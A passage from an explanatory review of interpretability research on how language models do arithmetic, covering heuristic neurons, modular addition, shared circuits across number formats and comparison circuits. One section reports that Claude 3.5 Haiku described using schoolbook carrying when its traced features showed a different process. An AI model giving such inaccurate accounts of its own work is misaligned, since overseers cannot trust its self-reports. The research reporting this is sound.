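However, the network cannot add modulo 112 or 114. It has no input for the modulus and no symbol for any number above 112. The formula works for any modulus if $n$ is changed in $w = 2\pi k/n$, and Gromov derived formulas for all the weights of a network that does modular arithmetic. But a person has to make that change, because the trained network has fixed positions for its 113 numbers and a different modulus would require different ones.

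Every input to the network is an addition problem, so unlike GPT-2 small, it doesn't have to recognise its task from the wording of a prompt.

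## What is a "bag of heuristics", and could it add up to an algorithm?

A bag of heuristics is a collection of simple rules, each of which raises the logits of many possible answers. No single rule determines the answer, but together they can give the correct answer the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues (ICLR 2025) argue that language models do arithmetic this way, rather than by using a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

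The researchers studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, without training any of them further on arithmetic. The prompts were bare problems such as "226-68=", with two numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operations. Every number, including the answer, was a single token. Most of the published detail concerns Llama3-8B, but they report similar results for the other three models.

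### From a circuit to single neurons

To find the circuit for problems such as "226-68=", Nikankin and colleagues replaced one component's output at a time with its output on an unrelated problem, such as "21+17=", and measured how far the probabilities shifted from the first problem's answer to the second's. Most MLPs but only a few attention heads mattered. Three heads serve all four operations, and each copies either the first number, the operator or the second number to the final position. The MLPs in the second half of the model then raise the logit of the answer. GPT-2 small's year circuit has much the same layout.

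The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96 on average. This score is based on the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, so it isn't the percentage of problems the circuit gets right. If the correct answer were 158, and the circuit gave 158 a logit of 19.5 and 157 a logit of 20, its answer would be wrong, but it would still score 0.975 before the adjustment for a fully disabled model.

The researchers then patched individual neurons. For each operation, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers (1.5% of the layer) were enough for high faithfulness, or 3,200 neurons over 16 layers. When the sets for two operations were compared, on average 54% of the neurons in at least one set were in both. Nikankin and colleagues consider this overlap fairly low, but because the sets are the same size, it means about 70% of the neurons that matter for one operation also matter for the other.

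### Matching neurons with rules

Many of these neurons activated in patterns that a person could recognise. Nikankin and colleagues sorted the patterns into five types.

| Type of rule | When the neuron activates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | One of the numbers, or the answer, is in a certain range | An addition neuron that raises 250 to 259 the most |
| Remainder | A number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | A multiplication neuron for multiples of 13 |
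| Digit pattern | A number or the answer has certain digits | A 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place |
| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same | A subtraction neuron that raises 0 |
| Several answers | The answer is in a small, unrelated set (division only) | A division neuron for 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

Some neurons respond to both numbers and directly make suitable answers more likely. A neuron that responds to only one can't single out an answer, and it usually passes information to later layers. Some rules therefore depend on the output of others, although Nikankin and colleagues call the combination unordered.

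To match neurons with rules systematically, the researchers recorded each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. If a neuron directly raised the logits of answers, they multiplied its activation by its effect on the correct answer's logit to get its contribution to each problem. For each rule, they then compared the problems that fit the rule with an equal number of problems to which the neuron contributed most. They counted the neuron as matching the rule if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%.

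For example, 4,216 subtraction problems have an answer from 150 to 180. A neuron matches that range if at least 2,530 of its top 4,216 problems are among them. Only 9% of all subtraction problems have answers in the range, so a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But up to 40% of the neuron's top problems can have answers outside it.

The same threshold is much easier to meet for broad rules. The answer is from 0 to 100 in 56% of the subtraction problems, so an unrelated neuron would nearly match that range by chance. In division, 99.7% of the answers are from 0 to 100, and the procedure as described would match this rule to any neuron. Nikankin and colleagues list this rule among those for one division neuron. They also show a division neuron that matched no rule, so they may have applied the rule more narrowly than they describe.

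Overall, they matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one rule. This figure depends on their choice of rules and on the threshold, which they set by estimating by hand how many false and missed matches it would produce. They acknowledge that the types of rule reflect what people find easy to recognise.

### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the rules predict which neurons the model needs. For each rule, they took 100 problems that fit it and 100 that didn't, all of which the model normally solved. They then zeroed the output of every neuron that matched the rule. Accuracy on the problems that fit fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it usually fell less on the others.

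The model still solved most of the problems, partly because several rules apply to each one. The researchers therefore removed neurons from many of the rules that fit a particular problem, and this reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number from rules that didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from the rules that fit brought accuracy close to zero. The damage also seems fairly specific to arithmetic. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), earlier studies found that removing arithmetic neurons left many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

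These tests are good evidence that the neurons matter and that the rules describe them at least partly accurately, but weaker evidence that the neurons don't form an algorithm. In the network that learned to add modulo 113, removing any one of the five frequencies also made performance much worse, even though that network does have an algorithm.

How the rules develop during training is ambiguous in the same way. Nikankin and colleagues examined 13 versions of Pythia-6.9B, saved between training steps 23,000 and 143,000. The final rules appeared gradually. At each stage, the neurons that kept their rules to the end supplied 79% of the heuristics' total contribution on average. They found no sign of a different mechanism that later disappeared. But the modular addition network also built its algorithm gradually, over thousands of passes, before its accuracy suddenly improved. Pythia never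 became good at most of these problems, so it may not have reached any such change.

### Rules that leave only one answer

The answer to 226-68 is 158. One subtraction neuron in Llama3-8B activates when the answer is between 150 and 180. Suppose a second rule makes the model more likely to output any number ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both rules. A third rule, for answers between 140 and 160, leaves only 158. The second and third rules are invented, but Nikankin and colleagues found rules of both types.

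| Rule | 148 | 155 | 158 | 168 | 178 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The rules also have to be strong enough. If each adds one point to the logits, as in the table, 158 comes first but gets only 1.5% of the probability among the numbers from 0 to 999, so a small error elsewhere in the model could easily put another number ahead. If each rule adds five points, 158 gets 91%.

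The main objection to the term "bag of heuristics" is that if a model had enough rules to single out the right answer to every problem, the bag would be a correct procedure that runs in parallel.

One such set has a rule for each possible remainder when the answer is divided by 7, by 11 and by 13, which makes 31 rules. Each rule that applies to the answer adds a point to every number that leaves the same remainder for that divisor. If the answer is 158, the three rules that apply are those for a remainder of 4 when dividing by 7, 4 when dividing by 11 and 2 when dividing by 13. Since $7 \times 11 \times 13 = 1{,}001$, no two numbers from 0 to 1,000 have the same three remainders, so only the answer gets three points.

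The model could select the rules that apply without first computing the answer. 226 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 68 leaves 5. The difference is -3, which is the same as 4 modulo 7. The other two remainders work the same way. A table of every such subtraction of remainders would have $49 + 121 + 169 = 339$ entries, while a table of the original subtraction problems would have 45,451.

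Each rule about division by 7 leaves 143 possible answers, so none is much use alone. But the full set of rules gives the right answer to every problem in the range, using the same steps each time. It is therefore an algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which McCracken and colleagues compared with modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues list rules about remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13, but they don't show that any model has a complete set.

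Heuristics can also add up to an algorithm without running in a fixed order. A chip that adds two numbers consists of logic gates that each combine a few bits, and many of them work at the same time. Someone who examined the gates one by one would find only simple local rules, even though the whole circuit carries out an algorithm for addition.

Deciding whether a rule applies also takes some arithmetic. A neuron that activates only when the answer to a subtraction problem is between 150 and 180 needs a signal that depends on the difference between the two numbers. It might add a signal that grows with the first number and subtract one that grows with the second, which is a rough subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues say relatively little about this stage. They found neurons in the first MLP that respond to features of a single number, such as being above 100 or ending in 8, and suggest that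 later neurons build on them.

### What the errors show

A complete set of rules would make no mistakes, but all four models do. The table gives the percentage of problems they solved.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

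The two weaker models do best on division largely because half of those problems have the answer 0. Their rules don't guarantee a correct answer, and their success varies with the size of the numbers. GPT-J did much better on addition in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, which used only numbers below 100, though differences in the prompts may explain part of the gap.

Because of these mistakes, none of the models has an algorithm for any of the four operations over this whole range. This is the best reply to the objection. Rules that together produced every correct answer would be an algorithm, but the rules in these models get some answers wrong. The reply is stronger for Pythia's subtraction than for Llama3-70B's, where the 1% of mistakes might come from a sound procedure that occasionally goes wrong.

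Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it didn't, to find the cause of its mistakes. On average, more neurons matched the unsolved problems than the solved ones, contrary to the researchers' suspicion that too few rules applied to the unsolved problems. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower for the unsolved problems. The researchers concluded that the model has relevant rules but that these promote the right answer too weakly, either because a neuron doesn't activate when it should or because it barely raises the right number's logit.

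The difference was small, and the measure covers only the correct answer. Mistakes also depend on how much the model's neurons boost wrong answers, so the cause of most mistakes is still unclear.

Some mistakes happen after the arithmetic is finished. *Arithmetic in the Wild* tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. The model often answered wrongly, so the researchers patched its internal signals into an ordinary addition problem. In 63% of these tests, the patched model gave the right sum, which is 10 + 20 = 30 for the October question. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

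The kind of rules a model learns may be better evidence of whether it has an algorithm than the number of mistakes it makes. Rules about remainders or last digits fit together into a system with a short description. The division neuron for 1, 2, 7 and 8 doesn't seem to belong to any such system and looks more like part of a lookup table. If many of the important neurons are like this, the model has probably learned a collection of separate heuristics, even if its answers are accurate.

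### A board game made of rules

Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on random games of the board game Othello. It predicts legal next moves from the moves so far, and its most likely move is illegal about once in 10,000 predictions. Researchers found 610 neurons that each respond very reliably to arrangements of pieces that make one particular move legal. They also found rules the model uses to work out who owns each piece. These rules are sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the result.

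Othello has 1,036 arrangements that matter for deciding whether a move is legal. A network that recognised all of them and knew the position of every piece would never make a mistake about legality. A list of local checks is a natural solution here, because a conventional program would also check the squares one at a time. Nikankin and colleagues accept that heuristics can be enough for a board game, but they think no heuristic is likely to work for all the possible results in arithmetic. That is true of each heuristic alone, but the 31 remainder rules show that a set of them can cover every result.

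### Is a bag of heuristics all there is?

The forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* extends the idea to all neural networks. It defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" that a network learns from its training data. Any basic logical operation, arithmetic operation or lookup qualifies. On this view, a network generalises when it combines its heuristics in ways that didn't occur in training. Even planning could consist of heuristics, and explaining a single prediction might take between a thousand and a million of them.

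This definition is much broader than the usual one, because it doesn't require that a heuristic can fail. The network that adds by rotation would also count as a bag of heuristics, since each of its multiplications is a simple function. So would Euclid's method, if a network carried out its divisions and comparisons. Under this definition, even if everything is a bag of heuristics, some networks may still have learned algorithms.

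The post's greatest weakness, it admits, is that anything can be broken down into heuristics if the bag is large enough. It responds that the resulting explanations will be understandable to people, which could turn out to be false. But understandable parts don't guarantee an understandable whole. Every logic gate in a computer is easy to understand, yet understanding them all wouldn't tell you what program the computer was running.

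The post also warns that simple heuristics are easier for researchers to find than complicated structures. This could affect the arithmetic results, because Nikankin and colleagues started with patterns they could recognise in single neurons. A procedure spread over many neurons would probably have looked to them like a collection of separate rules.

### Two descriptions of the same neurons

The waves and circles that other researchers have found in language models may be these same rules described another way. A neuron that activates when the answer is even follows a remainder rule, but its activation is also a wave that repeats every two numbers. "Ends in 8" corresponds to a wave that repeats every ten numbers, and a broad range to part of a much longer wave. Nikankin and colleagues consider these waves only part of the mechanism, though a part that many heuristics rely on.

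*Arithmetic in the Wild* supports a close connection between heuristics and algorithms. It identified 28 neurons in one MLP of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer, that help with ordinary addition and with questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into separate groups, and each group computes where the sum falls on a wave of a particular period. When the researchers patched signals from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model raised the probability of 114 as well as 14. They suggest this is because the model never needs the hundreds digit for questions about months. If so, it can handle a number's last digits separately from its overall size.

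*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives a third description, in which a model has separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits. "Modular" refers to these separate circuits, not to clock arithmetic. One neuron in the units circuit activates for even results, as a remainder heuristic would. The paper suggests that such neurons could be approximate versions of small routines for each digit position, which would make heuristics part of digit-by-digit arithmetic instead of an alternative to it. This suggestion is based on a small exploratory analysis, and the paper calls the results preliminary.

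A single neuron for even results could therefore appear in all three accounts, but they make different predictions about the rest of the model. If waves of period 2, 5 and 10 account for most of the computation, the neurons should respond similarly to all numbers with the same last digit. A looser bag of rules could have gaps, such as a neuron that responds to most even numbers but not to 226. The multiplication neuron for multiples of 13 also doesn't obviously fit a system based on decimal digits. The accounts probably overlap a lot for addition and less for multiplication and division.

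### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, the same type of tool that Goodfire later applied to GPT-2 small. To label the addition features, they plotted which of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 activated each one.

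For 36+59, the model uses two paths at the same time. One path estimates the sum. Its feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. Its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

In the method taught in schools, you carry a 1 from the units to the tens. The approximate path makes this unnecessary if its estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. When the true sum is 95, an estimate of 92 gives the right answer, but an estimate of 89 would give 85. If the estimates were always close enough, the two paths together would be an algorithm for two-digit addition. Lindsey and colleagues traced individual examples and didn't establish that the estimates are close enough for every sum.

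The last-digit path depends on memorised associations, since the feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a table of one-digit sums. There are only 55 such pairs, ignoring order, and each is used in many larger sums. The digit-by-digit comparison of two numbers reuses its stored facts in the same way.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in many texts with no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it activated where an observation had started at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It also activated in academic citations, such as one for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was using the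 feature to add.

The model can also use the result of an addition as an intermediate step. The features for 4 and 5 normally push it towards answering 9. When the prompt shows that another step follows, as in $(4+5) \times 3$, they also activate features that use 9 to reach 27.

This is much more flexible than anything researchers have found in GPT-2 small's year circuit. But the model still has to recognise that a citation or a table calls for addition, and Lindsey and colleagues don't know how it does this. It could rely on many cues to do so, even if the addition itself is exact.

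The researchers also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the features they found for the sum didn't include a carry, and they found the same features when the sum was part of this conversation. They think the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. A model's description of a schoolbook algorithm is therefore poor evidence that it uses one.

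The reply was partly right, because the model did use the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The tracing method could also have missed something. Lindsey and colleagues say it gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even their successful examples capture a small fraction of what the model does. Their evidence for the two paths is therefore stronger than their evidence that the model doesn't carry.

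## Does sharing a circuit predict success in larger models?

GPT-2 small uses its year circuit for prices as well as wars, and Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one addition feature for written sums, tables and citations. This kind of sharing doesn't guarantee success. GPT-2 small also uses the year circuit when a prompt puts the end year first, and the model then gives the wrong answer. So researchers can't find a circuit on prompts that a model handles well and assume that the model will succeed on other kinds of prompt where it uses the same circuit. Sharing a circuit can only help if both kinds of prompt call for the same operation.

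### Sums in digits and in words

Arithmetic easily meets this condition, because a sum has the same answer whether it is written in digits or words. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat it as the same sum. The study gave 13 models the same 2,000 problems in digits ("44 + 22 ="), English words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), Spanish words and Italian words. The models came from six families and had 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each problem added or subtracted two or three numbers, and half of the problems required a carry.

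Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. Every model did best with digits, and no model did better in Spanish than in English or in Italian than in Spanish.

De Varda and colleagues paired each problem with a version that swaps plus and minus, such as 44 - 22. They then looked for the MLP neurons that make the model prefer its answer to the original problem over its answer to the swapped one. Patching every neuron separately would have taken too long in models of this size, so they used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once:

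$$\text{score}_i = (a_i - a'_i) \times \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on the original problem and $a'_i$ is its activation on the swapped one. $M$ is the model's preference for the original answer, scaled to be 0 on the swapped problem and 1 on the original. If a neuron's activation is 3 on 44 + 22 and 1 on 44 - 22, and each unit increase in activation raises $M$ by 0.01, the neuron scores 0.02.

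This comparison uses the model's own answers, even when they are wrong. Most of its answers in the word formats were wrong, and using the correct answers would have identified neurons that could produce a correct answer instead of the neurons the model relied on.

The circuit for each format is the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores. The **overlap** of two circuits is the number of neurons they share, divided by the number in at least one of them. If two circuits of 1,000 neurons each have an overlap of 0.145, they share about 253 neurons. Two random sets of 1,000 neurons would share about ten, because each set contains 1% of the model's neurons.

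A problem's **loading** is the total score, on that problem, of all the neurons in the digit circuit. It roughly estimates how much the model's answer to a sum written in words depends on the neurons it uses for sums written in digits.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy, across models | Median correlation of loading with correctness, across problems |
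|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 0.38 (significant in 12 of 13 models) |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.32 (11 of 13) |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 0.29 (9 of 13) |

The three word formats rank in the same order by overlap as by accuracy in every model. This is weak evidence that overlap causes success. The models probably saw more English than Spanish during training, and more Spanish than Italian, and greater exposure to a language could have raised both overlap and accuracy. The correlations across models have a similar problem, since a generally better model might have both more overlap and higher accuracy.

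The results for loading are more convincing because they come from comparing problems within one model and one format. But they are modest, since a correlation of 0.38 means that loading accounts for about 14% of the variation in whether the model gets a problem right.

The models almost never gave the right answer when loading was low, and although they were right more often when it was high, they still made many mistakes. We would expect this if the digit neurons perform one necessary step among several, because the model also has to interpret "forty-four" correctly and put the answer in the right form. De Varda and colleagues conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success.

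But failure is easy to predict in these formats. For a model with the median accuracy in Italian, always predicting failure would be right 93% of the time. To control for this, a further test on Llama-3.1-8B used problems chosen so that the model solved exactly 80% of them in each format. Loading still had correlations of 0.30 to 0.38 with correctness in the word formats, and a circuit found in any of the four formats predicted success in the other three. The digit circuit therefore seems useful mainly because models are usually right when problems are written in digits. A digit circuit found only from problems the model got wrong predicted almost nothing, but it was based on 400 problems instead of 1,600 and was probably noisier.

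Attribution patching only approximates the effect of an intervention, so the researchers also intervened directly. They ran each model on the swapped problem and replaced the digit circuit's activations with those from the original problem. The more this restored the original answer, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem in words. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and it was much larger than for random neurons.

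In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted success better than loading did. Uncertainty accounted for slightly more of the variation in English (11.9% against 11.0%) and much more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%), and it is far easier to measure. But loading added some information that uncertainty didn't contain, and it did at least as well as probes trained on 2,000 digit problems to predict correctness.

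### Repairing an answer by copying activity

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* reports interventions on the failures themselves. The researchers compared arithmetic in bare symbols, Python code and word problems, using three Llama-3 models that represent every number up to 999 as a single token. For each format and operation, they ranked the MLP neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, using only problems the model had solved. The shared circuit is the set of neurons that ranked near the top in all three formats.

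The model kept almost all of its performance on addition and subtraction when the researchers replaced the activity of neurons outside the shared circuit with averages. They did this only in layers after the first 16, and they left the attention heads unchanged.

They then looked for problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another. Suppose it solves 45 + 27 as a line of Python but answers "45+27=" with 62. The researchers ran the failed prompt again with the shared neurons set to their activations from the Python prompt. In Llama-3-8B, doing this for roughly the top 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. It corrected 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Results for division were less consistent, with about 90% corrected when the activations came from word problems. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost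 nothing.

All of these repairs corrected failures on bare symbols by copying in activity from code or word problems. The researchers conclude that failures across formats mostly happen because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because the model uses a different circuit.

A simpler explanation for the repairs is that the copied activity, which came from a prompt with the same two numbers, may have contained the answer. Similarly, writing the correct total on the last line of a failed calculation would fix the result without showing what went wrong in the earlier lines.

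Two other results in the paper make this likely. A probe could read the answer from the last position with more than 50% accuracy by layer 19 in all three formats, and with more than 90% by layer 29. The copied neurons were in layers 16 to 31, so most were in layers where the answer was already readable. The researchers also matched the shared neurons with the types of heuristic that Nikankin and colleagues found. For addition written in symbols, 1,813 of the 2,304 matches were with rules about the result, such as its range or its digits, and the other 491 were with rules about the numbers being added.

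The researchers describe a relevant control, in which they copy activity from a problem with different numbers. But their written results compare only matching problems and random neurons, and give no value for this control.

Suppose the control copies activity from 12 + 30 into the failed problem 45 + 27. If the model answers 72, the copied activity has put it into a general state for doing arithmetic, and the model has worked out the sum itself. If it answers 42, the activity carries either the other problem's answer or enough information to produce it. The paper's measure is the share of failures corrected, which would not distinguish 42 from any other wrong answer. Copying only the activity of neurons in layers 16 to 18, before the answer is readable, would be a stricter test of whether the rest of the circuit can finish the calculation.

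*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, which describes an older repair experiment, reports that GPT-2 medium chose the right colour for an object only 49.6% of the time, although it always chose one of the three colours in the question. Of the 32 most important heads for this task, 25 (78%) also belonged to the circuit for picking a name, a task the model did perfectly. So sharing most of these heads with a successful circuit did not make the model reliable at choosing colours.

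The researchers then forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, imitating what those heads do with names, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. To do this they had to know which two of the three colours were wrong, so the intervention itself could have given away the answer. There is evidence that this doesn't fully explain the gain, because later heads responded as expected from the name circuit, attending less to the wrong colours and giving more support to the right one.

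The Llama repairs do show that the later neurons have similar effects in different formats, since activity from a word problem would otherwise be useless in a prompt made of symbols. The types of rule are fairly consistent too. For addition, 54% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types in all three formats, compared with 20% to 25% for the other operations. Some agreement is inevitable, since a neuron's fixed value raises the same numbers whatever the prompt.

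### Two descriptions of a failure

These two sets of results seem to conflict. De Varda and colleagues found that the circuits for digits and English words share only about a quarter of their neurons, and that models fail when they don't use the digit circuit. The Llama experiments suggest that the circuit is shared and that failures come from its state.

Part of the difference is in the formats. The Llama experiments changed the text around the numbers but kept each number as one token, while De Varda and colleagues changed how the numbers themselves were written. A model has to assemble "forty-four" from several tokens before it can add. Each model also saw one worked example in the same format. If this led it to answer in words, the neurons that raise the logits of digits would have helped little, and the overlap would be low even if the model had done the same arithmetic.

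The choice of problems also matters. The Llama circuits come only from problems the models answered correctly, while the circuits for number words come from all problems, most of which the models got wrong. The number-word circuits therefore include whatever the models do when they fail.

The amount of sharing may not be very different. The shared circuit for addition in Llama-3-8B has 784 neurons. If the researchers drew these from the top 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, each format has 3,200 neurons, and about a quarter of them are common to all three formats. That is close to the share for digits and English, although being common to three formats is a stricter condition than being common to two.

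The remaining disagreement is largely about vocabulary. The same neurons are present whatever the prompt. If they contribute little to an answer, De Varda and colleagues say the model has not engaged the digit circuit, while the Llama researchers would say the shared circuit is in the wrong state. Both descriptions fit a model that usually needs certain late neurons to get a sum right and sometimes fails to activate them properly, but neither explains what goes wrong earlier.

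### Different routes to the answer

Some of the earlier steps are in the attention heads, which bring the numbers to the last position. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how little of this communication Llama-3-8B needs. For the first 15 layers, they replaced the signal at each position with an average over prompts of the same form that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. The signal could therefore indicate that the position was part of a sum, but not what the other numbers were. The last position could then attend to all the others for two layers, after which the rest of the calculation had to happen at that position, without further input from the others.

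For sums of three numbers, this routing circuit solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model solved. With 59 of the 64 attention heads in the two open layers removed, accuracy was still 95.5%. Three of the five remaining heads each attended mainly to a different one of the three numbers.

The researchers then used the same circuit on other ways of writing a problem with two numbers.

| Prompt | Solved by the full model (addition, subtraction) | Share of those still solved by the routing circuit |
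|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 96.2%, 89.9% | 85.4%, 98.7% |
| "The sum of A and B is", or "difference" | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| "If you add A to B, you will get", or "subtract" | 99.9%, 100% | 99.5%, 90.5% |
| Word problem about cookies | 99.8%, 99.4% | 0.5%, 2.0% |
| Python program | 99.9%, 100% | 0.1%, 2.0% |

The circuit works for plain descriptions of a sum but fails almost completely on word problems and code. The full model solves more than 99% of those problems, so it must use connections that the circuit lacks. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model needs extra components to interpret the text. In the Python program, for example, the model may have to connect the "a" in the print command with the value assigned to it earlier, and it may do this in the 15 layers where the circuit blocks communication.

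Not using a circuit is therefore a sign of failure only if the model has no other way to do the same job. Llama-3-8B seems to have more than one way of bringing numbers to the last position. It may have far fewer ways of turning them into an answer, which would explain why it uses the same later-layer neurons for symbols, code and word problems but not the same routing circuit. The experiments on those neurons left the attention heads intact, so they wouldn't have detected a difference in routing.

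De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that finding shared neurons does not show which computation those neurons carry out. Likewise, several kinds of sentence reach the same MLPs in GPT-2 small, but that does not show what the MLPs do.

### Several circuits for one kind of sum

A model's circuit can also change when the format stays the same. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition problems for Gemma-2-2b into 64 groups by how many digits, from one to eight, each of the two numbers had. He scored how important each of the model's roughly 79,000 connections was in each group, rather than deciding which ones belonged to a circuit, and compared the resulting rankings. A model is "circuit stable" if its rankings are similar across the groups.

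Sun treated two groups of problems as using the same circuit if their rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6. By this measure, the groups formed about five families. Problems whose first number was longer fell into a different family from those whose second number was longer. Swapping a long number and a short one could change the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, even though the sum stays the same. Within a family, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer.

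The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 there was only one, and near 1 every group was its own family. The differences in accuracy are better evidence that Gemma-2-2b lacks a uniform procedure for addition, because they don't depend on the threshold.

Sun acknowledges that different circuits do not always mean different procedures. Gemma reads numbers one digit at a time. To add 12,345,678 and 90 column by column, it would have to match the 9 with the 7, and if the numbers came in the opposite order, those digits would be in different places. A sound algorithm could use different connections to line up the digits in each case. Sun still sees duplicated machinery as a disadvantage, because a model that needs a new mechanism for every length will eventually run out of capacity.

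Circuit stability isn't always desirable either. Sun tested another model, phi-1.5, on logical expressions. Brackets make no difference to an expression that contains only "not" and a single truth value, yet adding them changed the circuit and cut performance by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer, so a model should process the two versions differently. Phi-1.5 also used different circuits for these, and its performance varied much less.

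### Comparison in different model families

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied whether different models share a circuit for prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". They selected six models that gave the right answer, "Yes" or "No", a higher logit than the wrong one on at least 98% of 1,000 random prompts.

This task differs from choosing a later year, where GPT-2 small receives only the start year and has to infer from the wording that a later number should follow. Here the prompt contains both numbers and the comparison symbol, and the model has to use them to choose between two answers. A table of every pair of four-digit numbers would need 81 million entries, compared with 97 for the start years. But a correct "No" doesn't show that the model could complete a sentence that requires a number larger than 1987.

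Bhardia and colleagues patched one attention head at a time, replacing its output with the one it had when the two numbers were swapped. The table shows how far this moved the logits from the wrong answer towards the right one.

| Model | Accuracy | Most important head | Next head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8% | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8% | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7% | 33% | 17% |
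| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% | 22% | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 98.1% | 23% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 99.8% | 8% | 7% |

In Qwen2.5-3B, the two most important heads are both in layer 24. Along the two directions in which the model's signals varied most, prompts with the answers "Yes" and "No" were mixed together before layer 24 and clearly separated after it. Adding one head's main direction to its output, or subtracting it, shifted the answer steadily and often reversed it. A head in layer 20 supplies information to both layer 24 heads.

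In the other Qwen models, the separation also appears just after the layer that contains the most important head. In all four, it appears 60% to 67% of the way through the network. In Llama and Gemma, the separation begins only about 40% of the way through, before the layer with the most important head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that those heads pass on or strengthen a comparison that other components have already made.

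The evidence for a different circuit is stronger for Gemma than for Llama. No head stands out in Gemma, but the gap in importance between Llama's top two heads is larger than in Qwen2.5-7B. The plots also show only two directions, so the answer could have been present earlier in the Qwen models without appearing in the plots.

Some of the difference may come from how the models tokenize numbers. Llama-3 splits 1923 into two tokens, while Qwen and Gemma use one token per digit. Gemma still seems to compare numbers differently from Qwen, so tokenization can't be the whole explanation.

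Six models with nearly the same accuracy thus appear to use at least two kinds of circuit. A model can succeed without sharing another model's circuit, even if it usually needs its own digit circuit to solve a sum written in words.

The Qwen2.5-3B circuit also looks more uniform than Gemma-2-2b's addition. The same two heads were the most important for numbers with two, four and eight digits. In all six models, patching the first digits, or the token that contains them, clearly affected the answer. An algorithm that compares digits from left to right would produce this pattern, but so would a heuristic that uses only the first few digits.

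The high accuracies barely help distinguish an algorithm from a heuristic. If the four-digit numbers were drawn evenly from 1000 to 9999, a model that compared only the first two digits, and guessed when they matched, would be right about 99.4% of the time. It would make about six mistakes on 1,000 prompts, compared with two for the best models in the table.

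## Which other tests could tell the three apart?

Finding a circuit shows which parts of a model produce an answer, but not what procedure they carry out. GPT-2 small's year circuit could contain either a table of years or a comparison procedure, and either would work in prompts about prices as well as wars. De Varda and colleagues say that researchers will have to link a model's parts to its procedure before they can guarantee that its answers are correct, rather than predict statistically whether they will be.

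### How firm is the circuit evidence?

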